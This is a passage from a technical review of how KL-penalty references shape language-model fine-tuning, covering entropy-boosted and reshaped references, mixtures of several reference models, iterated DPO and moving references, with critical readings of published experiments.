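where H_t is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution at position t, and s and h set the size of the boost and the entropy at which it begins. They used s = 0.3 and h = 1.2. If 20 tokens are equally likely, H_t is about 3.0 and the factor is 1.54.

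The factor depends on the position and is the same for every token the policy could choose there. Suppose a solution can open in a common way or a rare one, and everything after either opening is certain. Both solutions receive the same factor at the opening, so q leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If only one opening leads to another uncertain position, q favors that one. The branch version favors paths through uncertain positions, regardless of whether those paths are rare or correct.

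Lee and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a rare solution whose first step has an entropy of 5.0 and a common one whose first step has an entropy of 0.1. But both steps follow the same prompt, so they have the same entropy under the definition of H_t. The remaining steps are too certain to receive a boost, so q would not change the ratio between the solutions.

In theory, the bonus can also be as large as the reward for correctness. At the β of 0.05 used in the experiments, each position with 20 equally likely tokens adds 0.022 to the reward, so a response with 47 more such positions than another gains about as much as it would from being correct.

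The implementation probably has a different effect, because of the problem with KL estimates in the loss that Shah and colleagues and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) both describe. Lee and colleagues use GRPO's lower-variance estimate with q π_ref in place of π_ref, and the official code, published by tally0818 as *SAGE*, builds on a standard GRPO trainer. With u = q_t π_ref/π at a given position, the estimate is u − log u − 1, and its gradient is (1 − u)∇log π. Averaging over tokens sampled from the policy leaves

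−q_t Σ π_ref ∇log π = q_t ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. On average, q_t therefore strengthens the pull towards the ordinary reference at uncertain positions. At a position with 20 equally likely tokens, it has the same effect as raising β from 0.05 to 0.077. Earlier tokens get no credit for leading to such a position.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a correction that keeps the value of this estimate but gives it an unbiased gradient. For the branch version, that correction alone would remove the average effect of q_t, because log q_t is constant across tokens and the average of ∇log π is zero. To train towards the theoretical target, a developer would have to add β log q to the reward for the whole response.

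### Results on mathematics

Lee and colleagues first gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B brief supervised training, then ran reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on 60 problems from AIME, 40 from AMC23 and 134 of the hardest from MATH-500. The table shows the plain average of the three test-set scores.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 0.227 | 0.708 |
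| GRPO | 0.266 | 0.714 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 0.258 | 0.701 |
| GRPO with forward KL | 0.265 | 0.727 |
| SAGE, random | 0.267 | 0.722 |
| SAGE, token | 0.252 | 0.718 |
| SAGE, branch | 0.284 | 0.729 |

The branch version had the best average on both measures, but by small margins. Its lead over GRPO is about three of the 234 problems with one attempt per problem and four with 256 attempts. On each test set, the two methods' one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. On pass@256, the branch version leads forward KL by only 0.002.

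The standard deviations may be too small. The training settings list a single random seed, and tally0818's evaluation code records results by seed, so the five seeds may be repeated evaluations of one trained model. The standard deviations would then leave out the variation between training runs.

Lee and colleagues also chose s and h by testing a grid of nine settings on AMC23, and AMC23 accounts for about two thirds of the average pass@1 gain over GRPO. Six of the nine settings scored below GRPO's 0.430 there. The gain might be smaller on problems that weren't used to choose s and h.

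Other experiments give mixed support. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the branch version scored 0.452 on pass@1 and 0.774 on pass@64, compared with 0.449 and 0.771 for GRPO. The model's pass@64 was 0.778 before training, so neither method preserved its coverage. On Minerva, a separate mathematics test, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 0.572 to 0.477, and the branch version scored only 0.006 higher than GRPO.

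Adding the branch version to two other algorithms, BNPO and DAPO, raised average pass@256 by 0.016 in both cases. But the comparison runs had no KL penalty, so these gains could come from restoring the penalty rather than from reshaping the reference.

Lee and colleagues also looked for changes in reasoning by classifying correct AIME solutions with keywords. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.8% of solutions after GRPO and 3.3% after branch training. The increase is suggestive, but keywords can't show whether a solution's logic depended on contradiction.

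### How mistakes in the reward spread

MARA is selective only if the reward identifies good answers correctly. The table shows what happens in the three-answer example at β = 0.5 if the verifier mistakenly gives the wrong answer a reward of 1.

| Target | Wrong answer's probability, accurate rewards | Wrong answer's probability, verifier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.7% | 5% |
| Flattened reference, γ = 0.5 | 2.2% | 14% |
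| Entropy bonus | 6.3% | 33% |
| MARA | 0.5% | 33% |

With an ordinary reference, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts stays rare if it was rare under the reference. MARA makes it as likely as each correct answer. If the verifier wrongly accepts many strange strings, together they can take most of the probability. MARA also boosts correct answers with garbled reasoning, because their low reference probability gives them a large bonus.

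*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with a noisy verifier and finds that, without a KL penalty, bad answers eventually either disappear or replace the good ones. With a KL penalty towards the reference, training settles at a stable mix of the two. MARA weakens the penalty's protection against bad answers that the verifier mistakenly accepts, because it removes their disadvantage under the reference.

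SAGE's guide doesn't use the reward, so a verifier's mistake doesn't affect q directly. The guide can still boost the wrong responses, especially long ones with many uncertain positions. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) takes a different selective approach, in which the reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's outputs. The resulting constraint strengthens when outputs degrade and relaxes when they improve. In dialogue and code generation, this allowed higher rewards and stable training even when the policy moved far from the reference. Such a constraint could catch garbled text, but it doesn't by itself even out the probabilities of good answers.

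### From verifiable rewards to preferences

With a verifier, the threshold is obvious, but a learned reward model gives a continuous score, so the developer has to choose the threshold. With a small β, a response just below it can be thousands of times rarer than one just above it. Among responses above the threshold, MARA ignores differences in reward, including those that reflect real differences in quality. It also makes two acceptable answers equally likely even when 70% of people prefer one of them.

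A percentile threshold always lets some responses through, even if the whole batch is poor. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead sets a quality threshold for each prompt using a frozen reference policy, and rewards diversity only above it. This accounts for differences between prompts, but still depends on the accuracy of the quality score.

Typicality bias can also keep unusual answers below the threshold. With κ = β = 0.5, the three answers in the example have biased rewards of about 0.82, 0.31 and −1.50. At a threshold of 0.3, both correct answers count as good and MARA makes them equally likely, which removes the bias between them. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first counts as good, and it remains 7.84 times as likely as the second.

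MARA doesn't transfer directly to DPO, because a preference pair shows which response is better but not whether either is good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed data in which several attempts by an AI agent branch from the same state and are labeled as successes or failures. Its training targets are set relative to the reference and are meant to keep several successful branches. Ordinary chat preferences rarely come with such labels, so the WildChat experiment is the most direct evidence that selective reshaping can work with learned preferences, though it covers only one small model.

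### Answers the policy never samples

Neither method can help much with answers that the reference almost never produces. As with distilled references, the main obstacle is that the policy rarely samples them. The formula for the optimum is less of an obstacle, because at β = 0.05 the optimum would give nearly all the probability to a problem's only correct answer even if its reference probability were one in a million.

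The training settings in *SAGE* allow at most 64,000 sampled responses to 2,000 problems, or 32 per problem. If the policy's probability of producing a particular solution stayed at one in a thousand, that solution would have only a 3% chance of appearing in 32 samples. MARA adds a bonus only after a batch contains both a good response and a more typical good response to compare it with. SAGE can make some kinds of path more common before the policy finds a correct answer, but its branch factor falls to 1 wherever the policy is nearly certain.

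*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts this limit. It keeps the policy within the range of responses that the reference covers, rather than making it match the reference's probabilities, and argues that sampling would practically never reach paths outside that range. Lee and colleagues suggest also distilling from a stronger teacher to add reasoning patterns that the reference lacks.

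## What happens when several models are combined into one reference?

Selective reshaping does little for answers that the reference almost never produces, but another model may produce them often. Suppose a developer wants the policy to stay close to several fixed models π₁, …, π_K, with weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to one. The natural objective penalizes a weighted sum of the divergences:

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ_k w_k KL(π ‖ π_k).

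Each divergence is the policy's average of log π − log π_k. Since the weights sum to one, the log π terms add up to a single log π, and the other terms combine into the logarithm of a product. This gives

Σ_k w_k KL(π ‖ π_k) = KL(π ‖ G) − log F, with G(y | x) = Π_k π_k(y | x)^(w_k) / F,

where F is the sum of the product over all responses. G is the geometric mixture of the models. Because F does not depend on the policy, the whole sum acts as one ordinary penalty towards G, and the optimal policy is proportional to Π_k π_k^(w_k) exp(r/β). In the ratio identity, the weighted average of the models' log ratios takes the place of the single reference's log ratio. A flattened reference is the special case in which the second model is uniform.

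The mixture weights are easy to confuse with the total penalty strength. If a developer keeps the old penalty at β and adds a second one at β, the mixture has equal weights, but the total strength is 2β, which halves the influence of the reward.

Forward KL leads instead to the arithmetic mixture A = Σ_k w_k π_k. The policy appears in KL(π_k ‖ π) only in the term −Σ_y π_k(y | x) log π(y | x), so the weighted sum of these penalties equals KL(A ‖ π) plus a constant. A developer can still use either mixture with either direction of KL, for example by building the arithmetic mixture first and then applying the usual reverse penalty towards it.

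### Agreement and veto

The table compares the two mixtures for pairs of equally weighted models. The last row uses the three-answer example, with a second model that prefers the other correct answer.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mixture | Arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.472, 0.472, 0.056 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 |

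In the first row, two concentrated models combine into an even one because their biases cancel. In the second row, two fairly even models combine into a geometric mixture that always gives the same answer, because the mixture gives zero probability to any answer that either model gives zero. Real language models never give exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If each zero were one in a million, each outer answer would have a probability of only 0.14% in the geometric mixture.

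The third row shows the best case for mixing. At β = 0.5, the optimum under the geometric mixture gives each of the two correct answers a probability of 0.496 and the wrong answer 0.008. Flattening the original reference left the correct answers at a ratio of 1.67 to 1 and raised the wrong answer to 0.022. A second model can do better than flattening because it contains information about which rare answers should get more probability.

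In an arithmetic mixture, a low probability under one model cannot rule out an answer that another model makes likely. An answer's probability under the mixture is at least w_k times its probability under model k, where w_k is that model's weight. The mixture's entropy is also at least the weighted average of the models' entropies. For two equally weighted models, the KL penalty toward the mixture is at most 0.69β larger than the penalty toward either model alone.

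The better mixture depends on why the models assign different probabilities to an answer. Suppose one model gives an answer 10% of the time and the other gives it 0.1% of the time. Before normalization, the geometric mixture gives it a probability of 1%, while the arithmetic mixture gives it about 5%. The geometric mixture is better if the answer is one model's characteristic mistake, but it also suppresses good answers that only one model tends to give, which the developer wanted to add.

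The arithmetic mixture is easier to sample from than the geometric one, because you can pick a model at random and generate the whole response from it. Averaging the models' next-token probabilities at each step gives a different distribution, in which a response can begin in one model's style and continue in another's. Exact sampling from the geometric mixture requires a sum over all responses, as it does with a flattened reference. But the normalizing term F cancels in DPO, so the combined reference margin is the weighted average of the models' margins.

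### How much data the theory requires

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, credit Aminian and colleagues with the first exact solution of the reverse KL problem with several references. Aminian and colleagues also analyze forward KL and bound the error introduced by learning the reward from n comparisons.

With reverse KL, the loss in the penalized objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, and the loss in reward alone shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With forward KL, the guaranteed rate is 1/√n for both. Cutting the error bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as much data at the 1/n rate and a hundred times as much at the 1/√n rate. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2025) obtains the 1/n rate for a single reference with sufficient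 coverage, so adding references does not improve the rate.

Combining several models into one reference can improve the constant, which depends on coverage. Coverage is roughly the largest factor by which a policy's probability for a response can exceed the reference's. In the table's first row, that factor is 10 for either model alone and 2 for the mixture. In the second row, it is infinite for the geometric mixture and 4 for the arithmetic mixture.

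A developer can't use these bounds to decide how many models to combine. The reverse KL bound contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, and at R = 5 this is almost 500 million. The bounds also rely on the assumption that the compared responses come from the mixture, but most preference datasets contain responses from other models.

### MRPO and the harmonic mean

An earlier method used an approximation. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, started from the same weighted sum of reverse KL penalties but considered an exact solution too difficult because the KL terms are nonlinear. Their method, MRPO, maximizes a lower bound on the objective. Since the logarithm is concave,

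Σ_k w_k log(1/π_k) ≤ log Σ_k (w_k/π_k),

and substituting the right side for the left makes the penalty larger. The reference that results is proportional to 1/Σ_k (w_k/π_k), a weighted harmonic mean.

The harmonic mean differs greatly from the geometric mixture for long responses. Suppose two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −100 and −160. Before normalization, the arithmetic mixture gives it −100.7, the geometric mixture −130 and the harmonic mean −159.3. The arithmetic mixture roughly follows the higher of the two probabilities, and the harmonic mean the lower. With MRPO's approximation, which uses the harmonic mean, one model's low probability therefore lowers the combined probability more than it would in the geometric mixture.

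Le and colleagues found that models from different families can assign the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds, which made training unstable. They therefore clip each additional model's log-probability to within a fraction ε of the first model's, which is also the starting policy. With ε = 0.05 and a first log-probability of −200, the second model's value must lie between −210 and −190. The log of the two probabilities' harmonic mean is −199.3 at the upper limit and −209.3 at the lower limit, so the second model can lower the combined value by up to 9.3 but raise it by only 0.7. Clipping also removes most of the numerical detail in the second model's log-probabilities.

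MRPO also sets the reference models' weights separately for each preference pair. Each model's weight is proportional to the absolute difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses, because Le and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign of confidence.

The main MRPO experiments combined Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B into one reference. On three large preference datasets, MRPO's accuracy in ranking test pairs was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than DPO's when Llama was the starting policy, but only 0.7 points higher when the stronger Mistral model was. On a small, difficult dataset with Llama as the starting policy, accuracy was 54% with DPO, 61% with MRPO and 45% with MRPO without clipping.

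Le and colleagues compute this accuracy by ranking responses by the log ratio of the policy to the reference, so changing the reference can change the accuracy even if the policy stays the same. Their benchmark tests avoid this problem. With three references, MRPO's average over six benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points above DPO's for each of three 7-billion-parameter models. One benchmark accounted for most of the gain in each model. For Mistral it was GSM8K, where DPO scored 53.7 and MRPO scored 60.5.

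### Seven references against one

Wu and Echarghaoui tested MRPO with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy. They also tested a simpler method that sums a separate DPO loss for each reference. Their new schemes weighted each reference by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its confidence on those pairs or its confidence on the previous batch, or found the weights by trial and error during training.

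The new schemes beat MRPO's original weights, but DPO with a single reference was usually better still. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, six of the seven single-reference DPO models beat every multi-reference method. On UltraFeedback, only one multi-reference method beat the single-reference models. It combined separate DPO losses using accuracy weights, and its lead was small compared with the error bars. This result is uncertain, because another passage in the paper lists accuracy weighting among the methods that failed to train on UltraFeedback.

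Weighting the models by confidence worked poorly. Phi-3-Medium was the most confident model but was often wrong. The confidence-based schemes gave it most of the weight, so they did about as badly as DPO with Phi-3 alone. Wu and Echarghaoui also object that MRPO's original weights use the labels of the pairs being trained on, but this objection is overstated, since the absolute difference is the same whichever response the label favors.

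The scores in this experiment compare the policy's average log-probability per token for the two responses, so they depend only on the policy. That makes them a cleaner test than MRPO's accuracy measure, though they don't measure the quality of the answers the policy writes. In the earlier DPO experiments with Mistral, weaker penalties improved ranking while the answers got worse.

There are also reasons not to read the result as a verdict on mixtures in general:

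- Neither multi-reference method used the exact geometric mixture, and the MRPO loss that Wu and Echarghaoui give has no clipping of the reference probabilities.
- They trained on 5,000 pairs for one epoch, with three or five random seeds and no full search over β or the learning rate.
- They divided log-probabilities by length and set β to 0.1, compared with SimPO's 2. If a reference's margin differs from the policy's by 0.5 per token, the pair's starting weight changes only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

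The small β may explain why six quite different references gave similar results. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is mainly a check on coherence and that the preference data supply most of the signal. That would be true of almost any reference at such a small β, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would help under a stronger penalty.

The harmonic mean also doesn't easily explain the runs on UltraFeedback that produced invalid gradients by the fifth batch, because its margin for a given pair always lies between the smallest and largest of the individual models' margins. A numerical problem elsewhere in the implementation is at least as likely to be the cause.

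### Averaging weights instead of probabilities

Running several references takes time and memory. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) avoids this by averaging the parameters of two supervised models into one network, often called a model soup, and using it as the reference. Both models start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data, but with different random seeds. The policy starts from one of these two supervised models.

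Averaging models' parameters can give a different distribution from mixing their output probabilities, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Suppose a network computes the logit difference between two answers as the product of its two parameters. One version has parameters 2 and 2, and the other has −2 and −2. Both have a logit difference of 4, so they give the first answer 98% of the time, as would any mixture of their probabilities. Averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network gives each answer 50% of the time.

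Averaging parameters works better for models fine-tuned from the same starting point, since their parameters usually stay close enough that the outputs change almost linearly from one model to the other. When they do, the averaged network's logits are close to the average of the two models' logits, so the network is roughly a token-by-token geometric mixture of the two. Models with different architectures can't be combined this way.

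The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred SALSA's answers to answers from PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run with a single supervised reference. Ties count as half a win.

| Benchmark | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 52.50% | 51.89% | 57.19% |
| Arena-Hard | 54.01% | 54.40% | 53.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.75% | 52.40% | 50.68% |

SALSA led in all nine comparisons, but most judgements were ties. If we exclude the ties and treat the remaining judgements as independent, five of the nine leads are too large to be easily explained by chance. PPO was also a weak baseline, since it barely beat the supervised models on most of these tests.

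In the most informative experiment, Chegini and colleagues varied the reference along the line between the two supervised models, while always starting the policy from the first. They used Mistral-7B, retuned β at each point, and evaluated the results on Arena-Hard. The midpoint did best, and using the second model alone as the reference gave a win rate of only 43% against ordinary PPO. The two supervised models differed only in their random seed, so starting the policy away from its reference can hurt even when the reference is just as good.

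Part of SALSA's advantage may come from the averaged model being a better model. Before any reinforcement learning, the reward model's average score on MT-Bench prompts peaked near the midpoint between the two models in both pairs SALSA tested. A run that also started from the averaged model would help separate the benefit of a better target from that of a different reference.

Chegini and colleagues also tried averaging two KL penalties, which is exactly equivalent to using the geometric mixture as the reference. This method won 47% and 48% of comparisons against PPO on the two benchmarks, close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance. If SALSA's averaged network resembles a geometric mixture, one possible explanation for the contrast with SALSA's results is that averaging the penalties also penalizes the policy at every position where the references disagree. For a single next-token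 distribution, this extra penalty is the term −log F, which is never negative. Over a whole response, it depends on the tokens the policy generates. The averaged network normalizes its probabilities at each token, so using it as the reference adds no such penalty.

### The failure with a strong penalty

SALSA worked only with a weak KL penalty. Its initial coefficient was 0.01, compared with 0.2 for PPO, which produced gibberish at 0.01. With a high coefficient, SALSA's responses shrank towards zero length, which Chegini and colleagues call the KL-Hack. They explain that an empty response has no divergence from any reference.

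SALSA's policy starts away from its reference, which makes this failure more likely because every token adds to the KL penalty from the beginning of training. If the divergence is 0.05 per token, the penalty on a 300-token response is 3 units of reward at β = 0.2 and 0.15 at β = 0.01. The quickest way for the policy to reduce this penalty is to write shorter responses.

The KL-Hack is a failure of the penalty's implementation or of the training process, not of the formula for the optimum. If the averaged model ends a response immediately one time in a million, a policy that always does so has a true divergence of 13.8. The measured divergence is zero only if the penalty leaves out the token that ends the response. Copying the averaged model also gives zero divergence, without shortening responses, so a strong penalty should lead there. Counting the end token should at least make the KL-Hack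 less likely.

### Mixing a reference with its own tuned policy

A geometric mixture of independent models can cancel their biases, but mixing a reference with a policy trained from it is different. If π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), then

π_ref^(1−λ) (π*)^λ ∝ π_ref exp(λr/β).

A normalized geometric mixture of the original reference and its optimum at penalty strength β, with weight λ on the optimum, equals the optimum for the original reference at penalty strength β/λ. In the three-answer example, mixing the reference equally with the optimum for β = 0.5 gives the answers probabilities of 0.723, 0.258 and 0.019, the same as training at β = 1. The ratio between the probabilities of the two correct answers stays at 2.8 to 1.

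The same holds for policies trained from one reference on different rewards. Their geometric mixture is the optimum for the weighted average of the rewards, so answers that tie under every reward keep the original reference's ratio. Combining these policies therefore doesn't broaden the reference if each is exactly optimal, but in practice it can undo part of the concentration that training added. If the trained policy's ratio were 6 to 1, an equal mixture would bring it back to about 4.1 to 1.

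Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this identity in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* to test penalty strengths without retraining. At each token, they add λ times the tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference's logits. A λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the tuned model, which corresponds to a weaker penalty. The method is approximate because it normalizes each token separately, which is also why token-level and whole-response tempering differ.

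They compared the approximation with retrained models on Reddit summaries, using λ from 0.5 to 10. The two methods had similar win rates, as judged by PaLM 2, and under both the original β of 0.1 appeared too strong. The gap between the methods in how often a model ranked the preferred summary higher widened as λ increased. In text generated with the chat model Zephyr-7B, words began to run together at λ = 10.

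Liu, Guo and colleagues also used the method to find a better setting for Zephyr. The model scored almost as high on MT-Bench at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1, so they retrained it at the corresponding β of 0.2.

| Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | not listed | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
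| DPO, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

The stronger penalty kept most of the supervised model's mathematical ability but slightly reduced chat quality. So changing β while keeping the old reference can recover a skill that might otherwise seem to require a new reference.

Combining logits doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two models' parameters avoids this but performed worse than averaging logits in the Zephyr experiment. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to match the mixture's next-token probabilities. It also proposes repeating the process with the new model in place of the tuned one. In theory, two rounds at λ = 2 give the same policy as one round at λ = 4, so any further benefit would have to come from the approximation or the training.

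## What happens when the reference moves during training?

A developer can repeat preference training, using the policy from one round as the reference for the next. Some methods move the reference much more often, either by copying the policy into it every few hundred steps or by averaging the two after every step. The penalty then measures how far the policy has moved recently rather than since training began.

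### Repeated rounds weaken the penalty

The result for two exact rounds of Pre-DPO extends to any number of rounds. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, so with the same reward r and penalty strength β throughout, K rounds from the starting reference π₀ give

π_K ∝ π₀ exp(Kr/β).

If each round trains to its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the next round's reference, K rounds at penalty strength β produce the optimum for the original reference at strength β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.02. In the three-answer example, five rounds at β = 0.5 cut the wrong answer's probability to about two in a million, while the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities stays at 2.8 to 1.

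The effect of a small difference in reward grows with every round. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.05, only 51% of labelers prefer the better one under the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the better one is 1.6 times as likely as the other after one round, 12 times after five and about 70 billion times after fifty. Nothing in the process stops this growth, because each round allows as much movement as the last.

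### Mixing the starting model back in

The developer can limit the total movement by using a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the starting model as the reference, π_k^(1−λ) π₀^λ, where λ is the weight on the starting model. To see where this leads, write π_k as proportional to π₀ exp(c_k r), so that c_k measures how strongly the reward has shaped the policy. The mixture is then proportional to π₀ exp((1−λ) c_k r), and another round of training adds 1/β to the coefficient of r:

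c_(k+1) = (1 − λ) c_k + 1/β.

Starting from c₀ = 0, the solution is c_k = [1 − (1 − λ)^k] / (λβ). As k grows, this approaches 1/(λβ), so the policy converges to

π₀ exp(r/(λβ)), renormalized.

No matter how many rounds the developer runs, the resulting policy is never further from the starting model than a single round at penalty strength λβ would take it. For rounds that each use β = 0.1, the table shows the penalty strength at which a single round would give the same policy.

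| Rounds | Reference is the latest policy | Reference is a mixture with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

### Games and self-play

The same mixture appears in methods that have no fixed reward. Most people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can represent such circular preferences. Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore treats training as a game in which a response scores well if it is likely to beat an opponent policy's responses. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy.

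The scores change as the opponent changes, so the formula for c_k no longer applies. But if training converges, another round leaves the final policy unchanged. That policy must then be proportional to π₀ exp(w/(λβ)), where w(y) is the probability that response y beats the final opponent. The starting model π₀ therefore still limits how concentrated the final policy can be.

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) runs DPO in rounds. In each round, the preferred response comes from a supervised dataset, the rejected response comes from the previous policy, and that policy is also the reference. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for diverging from the base model and weights the two penalties by α and 1 − α. This is exactly equivalent to using the geometric mixture as the reference, with λ = 1 − α.

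They ran three rounds on Gemma-2B and found that with α below 0.8 the policy stayed too close to the base model to improve much. They reported results only for α = 0.95. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the mixture seemed to help in the humanities and science categories, while mathematics, coding and extraction changed little. The mixture itself probably explains little of this, because with a fixed reward, three rounds at this setting (λ = 0.05) would move the policy as far as 2.85 rounds with no mixture. The limit for this λ is as far as the policy would move in 20 rounds with no mixture.

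The source of the rejected responses had a clearer effect. When Alami and colleagues drew them from the previous two policies, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.65 to 47.60 over the three rounds. When they used only the latest policy, it rose from 46.63 to 46.69. Some of the instability in self-play may therefore come from the data rather than the reference.

### Updating the reference within a DPO run

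Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference during a single pass over fixed preference data. Their method, TR-DPO (the letters stand for trust region), has two versions. The soft update averages the parameters after every optimization step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and leaves it alone in between.

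Their argument starts from DPO's tendency to make both responses in a pair less likely, which shifts probability to text unlike anything in the dataset. As the policy's margin between the two responses (Δ_θ) grows past the reference's (Δ_ref), the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, w = σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)), falls towards zero. So does w(1 − w), which scales part of the loss function's curvature. At β = 0.05, when the policy's margin is 60 above the reference's, w is 0.047 and w(1 − w) is 0.045, down from 0.25 when the margins are equal.

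Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a model in this flat region has trouble reversing a decline that began earlier. Copying the policy into the reference makes the two margins equal again and returns the weight w to 0.5 and w(1 − w) to 0.25. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the dataset, and both versions of TR-DPO moved less.

Restoring the curvature does not by itself move the model in a better direction, though. The reset also restores the gradient from pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, so training keeps widening their margins. With a fixed reference, the gradient from those pairs would have shrunk toward zero.

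With the soft update, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by (1 − α)/α steps. That is two thirds of a step at α = 0.6 and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8, the settings used in the main experiments. The two models are so close that their margins are almost equal, so every pair keeps a weight near 0.5 throughout training. The reference then does very little to restrain the policy, and how far the policy drifts depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. Ordinary DPO with a very small β also keeps the weights near 0.5, so it is the natural comparison.

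### Results of TR-DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one that they had trained from the pretrained model on supervised data and one that Meta had instruction-tuned. They also applied the same updates with two other losses, IPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance from a target margin, and KTO is designed to learn from single responses marked as good or bad instead of pairs. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores.

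| Loss and model | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3 Base | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO, Llama 3 Base | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO, Llama 3 Base | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| DPO, Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO, Llama 3 Instruct | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO, Llama 3 Instruct | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

DPO's gain of more than nine points on the base model is one of the largest from any change of reference. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues, replicating its setup without rerunning these baselines, so differences in code or hardware could account for some of the gap. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, moving the reference raised DPO's score on the base model from 15.9 to 21.3 (soft) or 20.2 (hard). On the instruct model, the score went from 32.6 to 34.7 (soft) or 32.4 (hard),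 which is within the margin of error.

In an earlier set of experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves, using Pythia models of three sizes on dialogue and Reddit summaries. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs on 500 prompts for each task. The hard update won more often than it lost in 15 of 18 comparisons with a fixed reference, while the soft update did so in only 10 of 18. Both versions of TR-DPO lost to ordinary DPO on summaries at 12 billion parameters. The researchers had chosen the settings on the smallest model, and the best values probably change with size and task.

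The most useful evidence comes from Pythia 2.8B models trained at several values of β. GPT-4 rated their answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Fixed and moving references gave similar ratings while the policy was close to the supervised model. As the policy moved further from it, ratings fell with a fixed reference but kept rising to a higher peak with a moving one. If training found the exact optimum, moving the reference would give the same set of policies as lowering β, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

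They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which counts how many phrases a model's outputs share. At equal Self-BLEU, the moving-reference models had higher ratings. This comparison holds diversity fixed, so a developer who lets the policy drift further to reach the higher peak may still end up with less varied text. Self-BLEU also can't detect when a model repeats one idea in different words, which was the main loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

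### A slower average and a smaller gain

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) tested both fixed and moving references with *TUR-DPO*, a variant of DPO that rewards well-structured reasoning and gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with either a frozen supervised reference or an exponential moving average (EMA) that kept 99.5% of the old reference at each update.

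| Task | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, EMA | Calibration error, fixed | Calibration error, EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.4 | 62.8 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Open-domain questions | 44.7 | 45.1 | 0.102 | 0.096 |

A gain of 0.4 points is about five of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, too few to distinguish from chance. Calibration improves slightly on both tasks.

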